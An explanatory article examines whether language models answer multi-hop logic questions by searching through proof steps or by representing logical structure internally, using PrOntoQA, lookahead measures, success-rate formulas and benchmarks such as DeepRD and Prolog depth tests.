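# Do language models search through proofs at random or represent logical structure internally?

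## Two accounts of how a model reaches a distant conclusion

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text it is given. Such models can answer logic questions whose answers are not stated in the prompt and take several deductions to reach. Researchers disagree about how they do it. In the search account, a model tries deductions one after another, in the extreme case at random, until it reaches the conclusion. In the representation account, a model encodes the relations among the premises in its internal state and uses that encoding to answer. The accounts are compatible, since a model could search in an orderly way and store what it finds.

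Take this problem:

> Rex is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a yumpus. Every zumpus is a dumpus. Every yumpus is a tumpus. Every dumpus is a rompus. Is Rex a tumpus?

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) used invented words of this sort in PrOntoQA, a set of machine-generated logic questions, so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. A model may recall that cats are mammals, but it has to use the sentences in the prompt to work out what a zumpus is, because the relations between the categories change from one question to the next.

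The problem needs only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which lets us conclude "a is a G" from "every F is a G" and "a is an F". In logical notation, ∀x(F(x) → G(x)) and F(a) yield G(a). Each application of the rule is called a hop.

Two rules apply to the fact "Rex is a zumpus", so it is a fork, a point in a proof where more than one valid next step is available. On one branch, Rex is a yumpus and then a tumpus. On the other, he is a dumpus and then a rompus. Both branches end there. The starting fact and the two branches make up the search tree, which contains every step a prover could take from the premises, including steps that don't help reach the conclusion. The derivation is the finished proof within that tree. Here it reaches "Rex is a tumpus" in two hops, with "Rex is a yumpus" as the intermediate step. It uses three of the five premises: Rex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus,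 and every yumpus is a tumpus. It doesn't use the two premises about dumpuses.

"Rex is a dumpus" is true and follows in one hop, but it does not help answer the question. Saparov and He call a step like this misleading because its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not.

Papers use the term "proof tree" inconsistently, to mean either the derivation or the search tree. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), for example, the proof tree is the structure that grows as a program opens new goals while looking for a proof. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) distinguishes the structure of an existing proof from an automated prover's attempt to rediscover a proof. This distinction matters for language models because even a flawless derivation doesn't show, on its own, whether the model considered branches that the derivation leaves out, such as the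 dumpus branch.

### Deduction as path-finding

The example can be drawn as a directed graph with five points (vertices), one for each category, and four arrows, one from X to Y for each sentence of the form "every X is a Y." Rex starts at zumpus, because "Rex is a zumpus" is given, and each use of modus ponens moves him along one arrow. Answering "Is Rex a tumpus?" means finding out whether a path runs from zumpus to tumpus. The other categories Rex can be proved to belong to are yumpus, dumpus, tumpus and rompus, which form the reachable set of zumpus, meaning the vertices that can be reached from it by following arrows.

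*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses this correspondence to pose one task in two notations. In the first, a model gets a list of arrows, a start and a goal, and must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. In the second, it gets sentences such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" and must supply the next step in a proof that Alice can shiver. Each problem in one notation matches exactly one problem in the other.

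The graph also gives a measure of how hard a fork is. Saparov and colleagues define lookahead as the number of steps a solver must search from the start to find the goal. If P is the path to the goal and S₁, S₂ and so on are the paths from the start that share nothing else with P, the lookahead is

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }.

L is a minimum because a solver can identify the correct branch at a fork either by following it to the goal or by following all the wrong branches until they end. In Rex's case both branches are two hops long, so L = 2. A solver that looks only one step ahead sees yumpus and dumpus, neither of which is the goal, tumpus, so it has no reason to prefer either. Removing the sentence about rompuses lowers L to 1, because one step is then enough to find that the dumpus branch is a dead end.

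The equivalence holds for rules with a single condition. A rule such as "everything that is both a yumpus and a dumpus is a lorpus" needs two facts at once, and no single path provides both. Saparov and colleagues argue that the simple version is worth studying because almost any richer logic contains it, so a model that cannot find paths is unlikely to manage harder deductions.

A correct "yes" to the question about Rex is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Rex belongs to every category in the passage, so a model that says yes to any word it has just read would score perfectly. A solver can also follow the arrows backward from the goal without ever having to choose between branches, because only yumpuses lead to tumpus and only zumpuses lead to yumpus. Test designers know about such shortcuts, so PrOntoQA includes distractor sentences that block guessing, and for the path-finding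 task Saparov and colleagues construct a distribution of training graphs on which simple heuristics fail.

### From prompt to answer

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a list of numbers. A fixed sequence of layers then updates these lists. The numbers inside the model during this process are its activations. Within a layer, attention lets the computation at one token use information from others. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes each token as offering keys, which determine whether a later token retrieves information from it, and values, which carry that information. A forward pass is the computation through the layers that produces one token of output.

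To write a longer answer, the model adds each new token to the text and runs another forward pass. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in this way before its answer. If the model must reply "yes" or "no" at once, it has to fit both hops into a fixed number of layers. Writing "Rex is a yumpus" first puts the intermediate conclusion into the model's input, so only one hop remains.

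In most language models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at the premises cannot depend on a question that comes after them. If those activations already relate zumpus to tumpus, the model combined the two rules before it processed the question.

### Search, representation, and both at once

On the search account, a model with a chain of thought reaches the fork and writes either "Rex is a yumpus" or "Rex is a dumpus". The extreme version is a random walk, in which the model picks each step at random from those available. Half of these walks end at tumpus and half at rompus, where the model must go back to the fork, give up, or write a step that does not follow. Saparov and He gave a similar account of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. They treated the valid proof steps as a graph and described the model as walking through it, tending to go wrong at forks.

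A search can also be systematic, covering every alternative without needless repetition. Such a search would follow the dumpus branch to its end, return to the fork, take the yumpus branch and stop. A model that did this every time would still be searching, as the random walker does, but it would never fail on Rex.

In the representation account, the model's activations encode how the categories relate to one another as it processes the premises, and the model then uses the question to read an answer from that encoding. Qin and colleagues distinguish two forms that such an encoding could take. In retrospective composition, the model stores each stated relation as a separate link, zumpus to yumpus and yumpus to tumpus, and joins the links only when a query requires it. In prospective composition, the model combines relations as it meets them, giving each new item a position in a kind of internal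 coordinate system, so it can read the relation between distant items without retracing the steps. Retrospective composition has elements of both accounts, because the model stores the structure but must still do a small search along the links from zumpus to tumpus.

This is part of the mixed account. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on path-finding, analyzed their internals, and concluded that the models search from every vertex at once and store the results as they go. In the Rex example, the activations at zumpus after an early layer would record that yumpus and dumpus are reachable, while those at yumpus would record tumpus and those at dumpus would record rompus. A later layer would merge the sets at yumpus and dumpus into the set at zumpus, which would then contain all four categories. The model would thus follow both branches at the fork, and it would answer by checking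 whether tumpus is in the set. Because each merge joins paths built by earlier merges, the reach can double with each layer, from one hop to two, four and eight.

Some researchers doubt that models do anything of this kind. In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University offers the working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Such a model might get Rex right because the prompt resembles many others whose answer was yes. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) prefers to describe a language model as a Markov kernel, a function from the current text to probabilities for the next token, and attributes reasoning-like output to statistical regularities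 in the training data.

Højer's description differs from the random-walk account, though the two are easy to confuse. The kernel takes the whole text as its input, including the question, whereas a random walk ignores the goal. The description also leaves open how the model computes the function. A transformer is a Markov kernel whether it has a complete map of Rex's categories or no map at all. Højer's objection may well be a reason to avoid the word "reasoning", but the question of whether the model searches at random or represents logical structure remains.

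### Three questions that arguments run together

Reading a chain of thought can show, at least in part, whether the *written* reasoning contains a search. It does if the model moves to rompus, writes that this is a dead end and returns to zumpus, but not if it goes straight from zumpus to yumpus to tumpus.

A tidy chain of thought doesn't show whether the *forward pass* searches. The model may have chosen "yumpus" at the fork by luck, or its layers may have explored both branches before it wrote the word. Saparov and colleagues point out that writing out the steps reduces the task to choosing the next one, but that in the worst case a model can avoid a wrong branch only by searching ahead within the forward pass.

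The mismatch can also go the other way, when the text wanders but the computation underneath does something else. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the text a reasoning model writes is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside it, and the essay cites work in which strings of dots worked effectively in place of a readable chain of thought. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says nearly the opposite, that "the model is reasoning like a human would." The text of a proof alone is not enough to establish either position.

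Even a model that picks its proof steps at random must encode some relational structure, because it could not take a valid step without somehow registering that "every zumpus is a yumpus" links those two categories in that direction. A more informative test is whether the model represents a relation that no premise states, such as the one between zumpus and tumpus, before it has written any steps. Once it writes steps, it is harder to separate searching for a proof from representing the structure internally. Qin and colleagues note that later computation can use the activations behind a written step just as it can use those behind the premises, so a model that reasons in text may be revising its representation of the relations while it searches.

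### Mental rules and mental models

The contrast is older than language models. In *The psychology of proof*, Rips (1994) defended a theory that people deduce by mental proof, applying rules of inference step by step. On such a theory, an inference should get harder as its proof gets longer. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) argued that people instead build a mental model whose structure mirrors the situation and read unstated relations off it. For example, one premise might put A to the left of B, and another might put B to the left of C. Two more premises place D in front of A and E in front of C, and the question is where D is relative to E. A proof must first establish that A is left of C. If E is in front of B instead, that step is unnecessary, so the rule theory predicts an easier problem. Johnson-Laird reports that experiments found no reliable difference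 between the two versions, while descriptions that fitted two different layouts were much harder. The parallel with language models is loose, because Johnson-Laird's reasoners also search, for an alternative model that would refute their conclusion, and no rule theorist supposed that people apply rules at random.

The evidence in the dispute about language models comes from work on theorem proving, planning, the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and the psychology and neuroscience of how people and animals infer relations. Authors in different fields often address different questions, and few hold either account in its pure form. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) say that reasoning models explore unsystematically, but such models could still store plenty of structure. In *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang,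 Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) base their theory on random walks, but have the model aggregate many weighted paths instead of taking one. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) find that one system can both read answers from an ordered representation and derive them step by step.

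## What each account predicts about success rates

If models pick proof steps at random, they should fail more often as proofs get longer, by an amount that is easy to calculate. But a model with a complete but unreliable internal representation of the premises can fail at exactly the same rate.

### A walker that never turns back

Suppose a proof passes through d forks with b branches each, and only one branch at each fork leads to the conclusion. A blind walker picks the right branch with probability 1/b. Its picks are independent, so it gets all d of them right with probability

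(1/b)ᵈ.

If a model chooses branches at random, its chance of choosing correctly is one half at the single fork in Rex's problem and 1 in 32, or 3.1%, over five such forks in a row.

A model that picks the right branch at each fork with probability p gets through d forks with probability pᵈ. At p = 0.9, that is 35% for ten forks and 12% for twenty. Guessing between two branches gives only p = 0.5, so a model with p = 0.9 must be using some information about which branch is right. Perhaps it identifies the right branch at a fraction c of the forks and guesses among b branches at the rest, in which case p = c + (1 − c)/b. With two branches, p = 0.9 means c = 0.8. The information could come from a partial representation of the premises, a short search inside the forward pass, or a cue in the wording. The success rate is pᵈ in all three cases.

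These formulas assume that the model has to produce the whole path. If a test asks only for the next step, a blind walker scores 1/b however long the proof is. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models level off near this floor, at about a half with two branches and a quarter with four. Yes-or-no questions also have a floor, so a solver that finds the proof 12% of the time and otherwise flips a coin will score 56%.

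### Trying again

Now give the walker k independent attempts and a check that recognizes a correct one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵈ)ᵏ, so the success rate is

1 − (1 − pᵈ)ᵏ.

With p = 0.9, ten attempts raise the success rate at twenty forks from 12% to 73%, but at forty forks they give a success rate of 14%. For a 50% chance of at least one success, this walker needs 6 attempts at twenty forks and 47 at forty. The blind walker, with two branches per fork, needs about 727,000 attempts for the same chance at twenty forks.

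Without a way to check answers, a system might take a majority vote, but *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that on one family of graphs the number of short attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with depth.

It also matters whether a failed attempt has to start from the beginning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a solver that checks each step, keeps the first candidate that passes, and retries only the current step. If the check rejects a candidate with probability ρ, an accepted step is wrong with probability α, and the solver may try each step R times, it completes N steps correctly with probability at least

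[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In the hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all candidates, yet a solver with 12 tries per step and α = 0.0002 completes 100 steps more than 95% of the time, using fewer than 200 attempts on average. A solver with a 50% chance of getting each step right and no retries would practically never complete all 100. So random choices cause a steep decline in success only if the solver can't detect and undo the bad ones.

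That requirement is hard to meet at a fork. A validity check would accept "Rex is a dumpus", so the solver has to look ahead or backtrack to reject that step.

### Why accuracy can hold steady before it falls

Lu and colleagues consider a solver that does come back. It explores a binary tree of depth d, in which m of the endpoints are solutions, and a wrong first choice costs it only time. Its weakness is that at each decision point it omits one of the two branches with probability 1 − q, and then never sees anything beneath that branch. They give any particular solution a probability of qᵈ⁻¹ of surviving these omissions. The solver fails only if it loses all m solutions, so it succeeds with probability

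1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, with m solutions in place of k tries. The table gives its values for q = 0.9, along with two variants that each change one assumption.

| Solver (q = 0.9) | d = 5 | d = 20 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 66% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Eight solutions, the published formula | 99.98% | 69% | 12% |
| Eight solutions, each omission equally likely to hit either branch | over 99.99% | 98% | 69% |
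| Eight solutions side by side in one corner of the tree | at most 90% | at most 19% | at most 2.3% |

With eight solutions, accuracy stays above 99.5% up to depth 7. At depth 5, each solution has a 34% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all eight is only about 1 in 5,000. Deeper in the tree, each solution is unlikely to survive, so having eight makes success about eight times as likely as having one. The curve then falls at the same exponential rate as the single-solution curve, but roughly 20 levels later. Lu and colleagues conclude that an unsystematic solver can look competent on a benchmark of shallow problems and still fail on harder ones.

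The argument is sound as a warning about benchmarks, but its numbers depend on two questionable assumptions. The first is that every omission removes the branch the solution needs. If the solver drops one of two branches at random, it drops the needed one only half the time, so it keeps the solution at each level with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. The success rate at depth 40 then rises from 12% to 69%.

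The second assumption is that the solver loses each solution independently of the others. Solutions in a tree share branches, and one omission near the top can remove several at once. In the extreme case, all eight lie beneath a single point three levels above the bottom. The solver must then keep every branch on the way to that point, which caps its success at 90% at depth 5 and removes the plateau altogether. The two errors push in opposite directions, and their net effect depends on where the solutions lie. (There is a smaller discrepancy as well: Lu and colleagues describe d decisions but use the exponent d − 1. With d as the exponent, the 69% at depth 20 becomes 65%.)

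They also allow the solver more than d × 2ᵈ moves, which is about 21 million at depth 20. No model writes a chain of thought that long, so a model could fail at this depth by reaching its output limit, even if it never omitted a branch.

Only one derivation reaches the conclusion in a question like Rex's, so m = 1 and the formula predicts no plateau. If a model shows a plateau on problems with a single proof, something else must explain it, such as an ability to work out enough steps in advance to solve the shallow problems.

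### The same curve without a search

A model could instead encode every link in the premises, along with which ones lead to the conclusion, and not search at all. If it retrieves each link correctly with probability r, it gets through d links with probability rᵈ. At r = 0.9, its success rate is 35% for ten links and 12% for twenty, the same as the walker's at p = 0.9.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task of this kind. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with integers, then named one or more words per turn and asked for a running total. The instructions specified each step, so the models had nothing to search for. Qwen3-32B, the best model in their first experiment, still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. If each step succeeds independently with probability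 p, the longest task a model completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.99.

Other work finds or derives the same curve where no search is involved. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted pᴺ to accuracy on tasks in which models apply a given sequence of N operations to a grid or a set of variables, and the fit explained more than 90% of the variation. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) assumes that steps succeed independently and derives an accuracy of exp(−λκ), where κ is a problem's complexity and λ depends on the model. A step in this derivation could be a choice between branches or the retrieval of a fact.

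Measuring the curve's shape more precisely wouldn't settle the matter either. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though this effect was largely absent in models that reason before answering. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses an error rate that rises steadily with depth, which makes accuracy fall faster than exponentially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors concentrate at a few decision points, so assuming a constant error rate per token underestimates accuracy on long outputs. These papers address whether errors are independent and evenly spread, but a model that searches and a model with an imperfect internal representation could each make errors of any of these kinds.

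The two accounts give the same curve because d counts different things in them. For the walker it counts forks, and for the model with a map it counts links. If a proof has h hops and f forks, a model that is fallible in both ways succeeds with probability

rʰ × pᶠ.

When every hop starts at a fork, h = f and the success rate becomes (rp)ʰ. We can then estimate only the product rp from accuracy, not r and p separately. For example, perfect retrieval with 90% reliable choices, 90% reliable retrieval with perfect choices, and 95% reliability at both all give almost the same curve.

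Under the representation account, success rates need not decline with distance. In prospective composition, each item has a position in an internal coordinate system, so distant items might be easier to compare than neighbors.

### Changing something other than length

In a chain without forks, every category leads to exactly one other, so f = 0 and a walker that follows the rules can't take a wrong turn. Any decline in accuracy must then come from errors in the steps themselves, such as missing a link or misreading a rule. Accuracy does fall on such problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues saw this on plain chains. *SokoBench* (2026) reports it for box-pushing puzzles set in long corridors, and *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) reports it for logic programs in which only one rule could prove each conclusion.

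A model that searches at random can also misread a rule, so these results don't show that models never search at random. They do provide a baseline for measuring the effect of forks. Suppose a model solves 60% of ten-hop chains and 20% of ten-hop problems with a fork at every hop. If p is the probability of choosing the correct branch at a fork, dividing the second figure by the first cancels the retrieval errors and leaves p¹⁰ = 1/3, so p is about 0.9. The forks lower this model's success rate, but it still chooses far better than chance, which would give p = 0.5 with two branches at each fork.

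Adding branches while keeping the path length fixed should lower a blind walker's success rate but not that of a model that reads the answer from a complete map. Going from two branches to four at each of five forks cuts the blind walker's success from 3.1% to 0.1%. The star graph, which Saparov and colleagues used as one of their training distributions, is the clearest case. Several chains of equal length run outward from the start, which is the only fork, and the goal is at the end of one of them. With four chains, a blind walker succeeds 25% of the time whether the chains are ten or twenty links long, and with eight chains it succeeds 12.5% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that retrieves links with r = 0.9 succeeds 35% of the time at ten links and 12% at twenty, however many chains there are.

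The test also needs branches that lead into the goal and into the points before it, so that a searcher can't avoid the fork by working backward.

Extra branches also make the prompt longer, which by itself lowers accuracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that four open models averaged 99% on questions requiring no deduction when the program was 133 tokens long, but 86% when it was about 2,600. A fair comparison would add unrelated rules to the problem with fewer branches until the two prompts are equally long.

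Making dead ends longer doesn't change the success rate of a walker that never turns back, because it fails as soon as it enters a wrong branch. A walker that backtracks still reaches the goal but wastes more steps, so its success rate falls only when it runs out of room for more steps. With two branches at each of five forks, it goes down an average of 2.5 dead ends. That adds an average of 5 steps if each dead end is two links long and 50 if each is twenty, not counting the steps back.

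For the mixed account, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how a transformer could write out a backtracking search while each forward pass looks some way ahead. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. This establishes only what a transformer could do, because Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights of these deeper models themselves, and their proof that training can produce the search covers only two layers.

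A solver with limited lookahead can still rule out dead ends that stop within its range, even when the goal is beyond it. Lengthening the dead ends should therefore make no difference until they extend past that range, at which point the accuracy of the solver's first choice should drop abruptly to 1/b, the chance rate for b branches. A blind walker would be at 1/b for every length, and a model with a complete map would stay well above it. The test works best at a single fork, because sharp drops at many forks could blur into a smooth decline.

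Shuffling the premises doesn't change the logical connections between them. A model that picks at random among the applicable rules should therefore do equally well in any order, and so should a model that has already built a complete internal representation of those connections. Yet *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports performance drops of over 30% when the premises don't follow the order of the proof, and Rameshkumar and colleagues got near-perfect results on long chains once they listed the links in path order. A chain has no branches in either order, so choosing the wrong branch can't explain the difference. More likely, the model has trouble finding the next link, or it builds its representation as it reads and does so more easily when each sentence continues the one before. Order effects are therefore better evidence about how a model handles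 its premises than about whether it searches.

The table shows what the simplest version of each account predicts for prompts of equal length. The search column assumes a model that applies the rules correctly but chooses its steps at random. The representation column assumes a model that represents the complete logical structure internally but retrieves information from it imperfectly.

| Change to the problem | Search | Representation | Mixed: limited lookahead plus written backtracking |
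|---|---|---|---|
| More forks, same number of hops | Success falls | No change | No change within range; more backtracking beyond it |
| More branches per fork | Success falls | No change | First choices get worse only beyond the model's range |
| Longer dead ends | No change without backtracking; more wasted steps with it | No change | First choices drop to chance once goal and dead ends are both out of range |
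| Longer chain, no forks | No change | Success falls as rʰ | Success falls only through errors in carrying out steps |
| Shuffled premises | No change | No change if the map is complete; worse if shuffling disrupts its assembly | Worse if shuffling shortens the model's range |

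## Success rates on proof tasks

The finding that InstructGPT tended to go wrong at forks comes from PrOntoQA, a test that Saparov and He ran on InstructGPT and GPT-3 in September 2022. Both models are now obsolete, but the test is still worth knowing in detail because it grades every written step and shows how easily a success rate can mislead.

### PrOntoQA

Each problem starts from an ontology, a set of categories and the relations between them. The 3 to 10 categories form a single line, so that every zumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, and so on. A category can have a property, as in "zumpuses are feisty". A program puts an individual in a random category and moves up the line until the proof has 1, 3 or 5 hops. The last hop may lead to a property instead of another category. The program then writes the ontology as sentences and adds a statement, such as "Alex is hot", to be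 judged true or false.

The proofs branch because a solver at each category can either move to the next category or state a property. In a five-hop example from Saparov and He, Alex is a zumpus, and the correct proof moves through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, then applies the rule "every dumpus is not hot". InstructGPT reached dumpus correctly but continued to vumpus and numpus instead of applying that rule. It then invented a rule that led back to zumpus, concluded that Alex was feisty, and gave the wrong answer.

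In Saparov and He's original questions, the property being asked about appeared in exactly one sentence. A model could therefore answer by checking whether that sentence contained "not", and InstructGPT was almost perfect on such questions. To block this shortcut, Saparov and He added a distractor, a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unconnected category, such as "every yumpus is hot".

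A second program translates each sentence of the chain of thought back into logic and grades it in three ways, which Rex's problem can illustrate:

- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens alone. "Every zumpus is a tumpus" is only broadly valid, because deriving it takes a further rule that joins two general statements. "Every tumpus is a zumpus" is invalid.
- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one hop. Going straight from "Rex is a zumpus" to "Rex is a tumpus" is valid but not atomic.
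- **Utility.** A step is either misleading, like "Rex is a dumpus", or correct.

Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. In its five-hop proofs about invented categories, about 93% of steps were strictly valid and 6% were invalid. When one of its proofs failed, the first faulty step was most often a misleading one. In smaller models' failed proofs, the first fault was more likely to be an invalid step or a skipped hop.

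The 93% figure is weak evidence of how well the model chose its steps. After the model infers that Alex is a vumpus, every further valid step counts as correct, because only the step that departs from the correct proof counts as misleading. A model could therefore make one misleading step in every proof and still score highly.

With five hops and the premises in the reverse of proof order, 54.5% of InstructGPT's proofs counted as valid, but a model that failed to find the proof and guessed the last line would pass about half the time. This is because the measure accepts any proof whose final conclusion appears in the text and follows from the premises in any number of steps. Saparov and He describe accuracy in this condition as having fallen to chance. The 54.5% is therefore not strong evidence that the model's search was guided, even though choosing at random would find the proof only 3%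 of the time in a problem like Alex's, with two options at each of five categories.

Repeated sampling is more informative. Saparov and He sampled 40 proofs for each of 100 questions and kept the proof with the highest total probability, which raised the share of valid proofs only to 56%. In the failures they inspected, InstructGPT gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one. A search that chose each step uniformly at random would have no such preference. The failures printed in the paper look more like a habit of climbing, which is right at the first four forks of Alex's problem and wrong at the fifth.

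They also tried to teach InstructGPT to search by replacing the worked examples in the prompt with ones that follow a depth-first search, in which a solver pursues one branch to its end and backs up if it fails. The share of valid proofs was 55%, compared with 54.5% before. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign that the model learned to search from the examples.

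InstructGPT's performance depended a good deal on the content of the premises. When the ontology was true of the real world ("every cat is a carnivore"), the model took fewer wrong turns and its accuracy did not fall between 3 and 5 hops. When the ontology combined real names with mostly false relations, accuracy was slightly lower than with invented words. Saparov and He infer that the model used knowledge from training to skip hops.

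### Where the older benchmarks stand

Proofs in PrOntoQA have at most five hops, as do those in ProofWriter, a 2021 dataset of rules and facts in English. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026 on logic programs, and all were close to perfect at shallow depths. Four open models averaged 98% at depth 4. Those programs avoid the ambiguities of English, so the figure can't be read as a ProofWriter score, but five-step proofs probably no longer distinguish such models from one another.

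Large problems can also be easy. NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark, includes path-finding on graphs with at least 26 vertices in its hard category. Rameshkumar and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path in 99% of these graphs and DeepSeek's R1 in 96%. They calculate that the average lookahead is below about 1.8 because the graphs have so many arrows. A solver that searches two steps ahead can therefore handle most of them.

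### Forks and lookahead in DeepRD

Rameshkumar and colleagues built DeepRD, published in October 2025, to test much larger lookaheads. Its graphs have a lookahead of 2 to 800 and start with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. One branch leads to the goal, and the others are about as long. Each graph appears both as a list of arrows, where the model must give the whole path, and as a set of sentences about invented attributes, where it must give only the next proof step. The researchers tested R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, which are not. They also tested the larger o3 on a small part of the benchmark.

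On the lists of arrows, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero, at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. For the reasoning models, the drop came later, at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200. On the sentences, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. With two or four branches, their accuracy on the next step then settled near 1/B, the rate expected from guessing among B branches. GPT-4o appeared most accurate in this range, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it was guessing more often.

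The good results on the easier graphs rule out purely random search. Success falls to 1/B only on harder graphs, as the mixed account predicts, because the goal and the dead ends in DeepRD are about equally far away, so both move beyond a solver's range at about the same point.

The match isn't conclusive, because lookahead and branching both change the length of the prompt. A graph with B branches and lookahead L has at least 1 + BL vertices. At a lookahead of 64, that is 129 vertices for two branches and 1,025 for sixteen. A model that had no trouble choosing branches but sometimes failed to find arrows in a long list would also fail sooner with more branches. The path to the goal also lengthens with the lookahead, so the model has more links to retrieve.

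The failures on long chains without forks suggest that retrieval is part of the problem. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but R1 often omitted arrows in the reasoning that Rameshkumar and colleagues inspected. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limit and tended to write less as the lookahead grew, so lack of space didn't cause the failures. DeepRD can't isolate the effect of a fork, because its chains are shorter than its branching graphs. It also has only ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of branches (B), so the evidence for guessing comes from scores near 1/B at many lookaheads rather than from any single score.

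### Deep proofs without forks

Al-Negheimish and colleagues published a set of logic programs in October 2026 in which a solver never has to choose between rules. The programs are written in Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter uses rules such as "p holds if q and r hold" to work backward from a question to known facts. Half the questions have a proof, and for the other half the program lacks one fact the proof needs.

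Most rules have several conditions, and the solver must establish them all, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the proofs linear chains. The programs are designed so that the proof needs every rule. A depth-10 program has a median of 95 rules and 268 facts. At depth 22 the medians are about 2,400 and 6,400, and the prompt is about 62,000 tokens long. An ordinary Prolog interpreter takes about half a second on the largest programs.

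Most of the eight models scored near the 50% chance rate beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. The median program at depth 20 has 1,820 rules. A solver that applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time would apply them all correctly in only 16% of cases, so a model could fail at this depth even if its individual steps were very reliable.

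Deeper programs are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment with four open models. They wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about each, which kept the prompt the same while the proof grew.

| Proof depth | Accuracy, prompt grows with depth | Median prompt, tokens | Accuracy, prompt fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
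| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

With the prompt fixed, accuracy still falls by 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. Because the models have no rules to choose between, the fall suggests errors in retrieving or applying premises, which could occur whether models search at random or represent logical structure internally. Some failures occurred because two of the four models, both Qwen3.5, often ran out of output tokens before they answered.

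### A thousand people in a line

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simpler relation and far more premises. They told models, in shuffled order, that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and so on, for a line of 4 to 1,024 people, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They wrote two versions of each line and reworded some premises in the second, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

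In the main experiment, the models answered without a chain of thought. GPT-4.1 was right 98.5% of the time with 4 people, 94% with 128 and 77.5% with 1,024. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, scored 96.5%, 97.5% and 76% for the same sizes. These scores would be very surprising as results about chained deduction, because the answer for 1,024 people is 1,023 hops away.

But Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a model can answer the question with a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one premise, as being in front of somebody, and the person at the back appears in only one, as being behind somebody. Since the question is always about these two people, a single premise is enough to answer it, however long the line is. The decline with length could therefore come from the difficulty of finding one sentence among a thousand.

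A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to deduction. Models must decide whether a goal follows from rules such as "if a and b, then c", with invented words in place of the letters. In the negative cases, a rule still concludes the goal but the derivation is broken elsewhere, so finding that rule isn't enough to tell whether the goal follows. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of chance on the original wording. In the ordering test, GPT-4.1, one of the eight, judged 99.5% of the lines of 32 people correctly. The two tasks differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests the models weren't following the whole chain in the ordering test.

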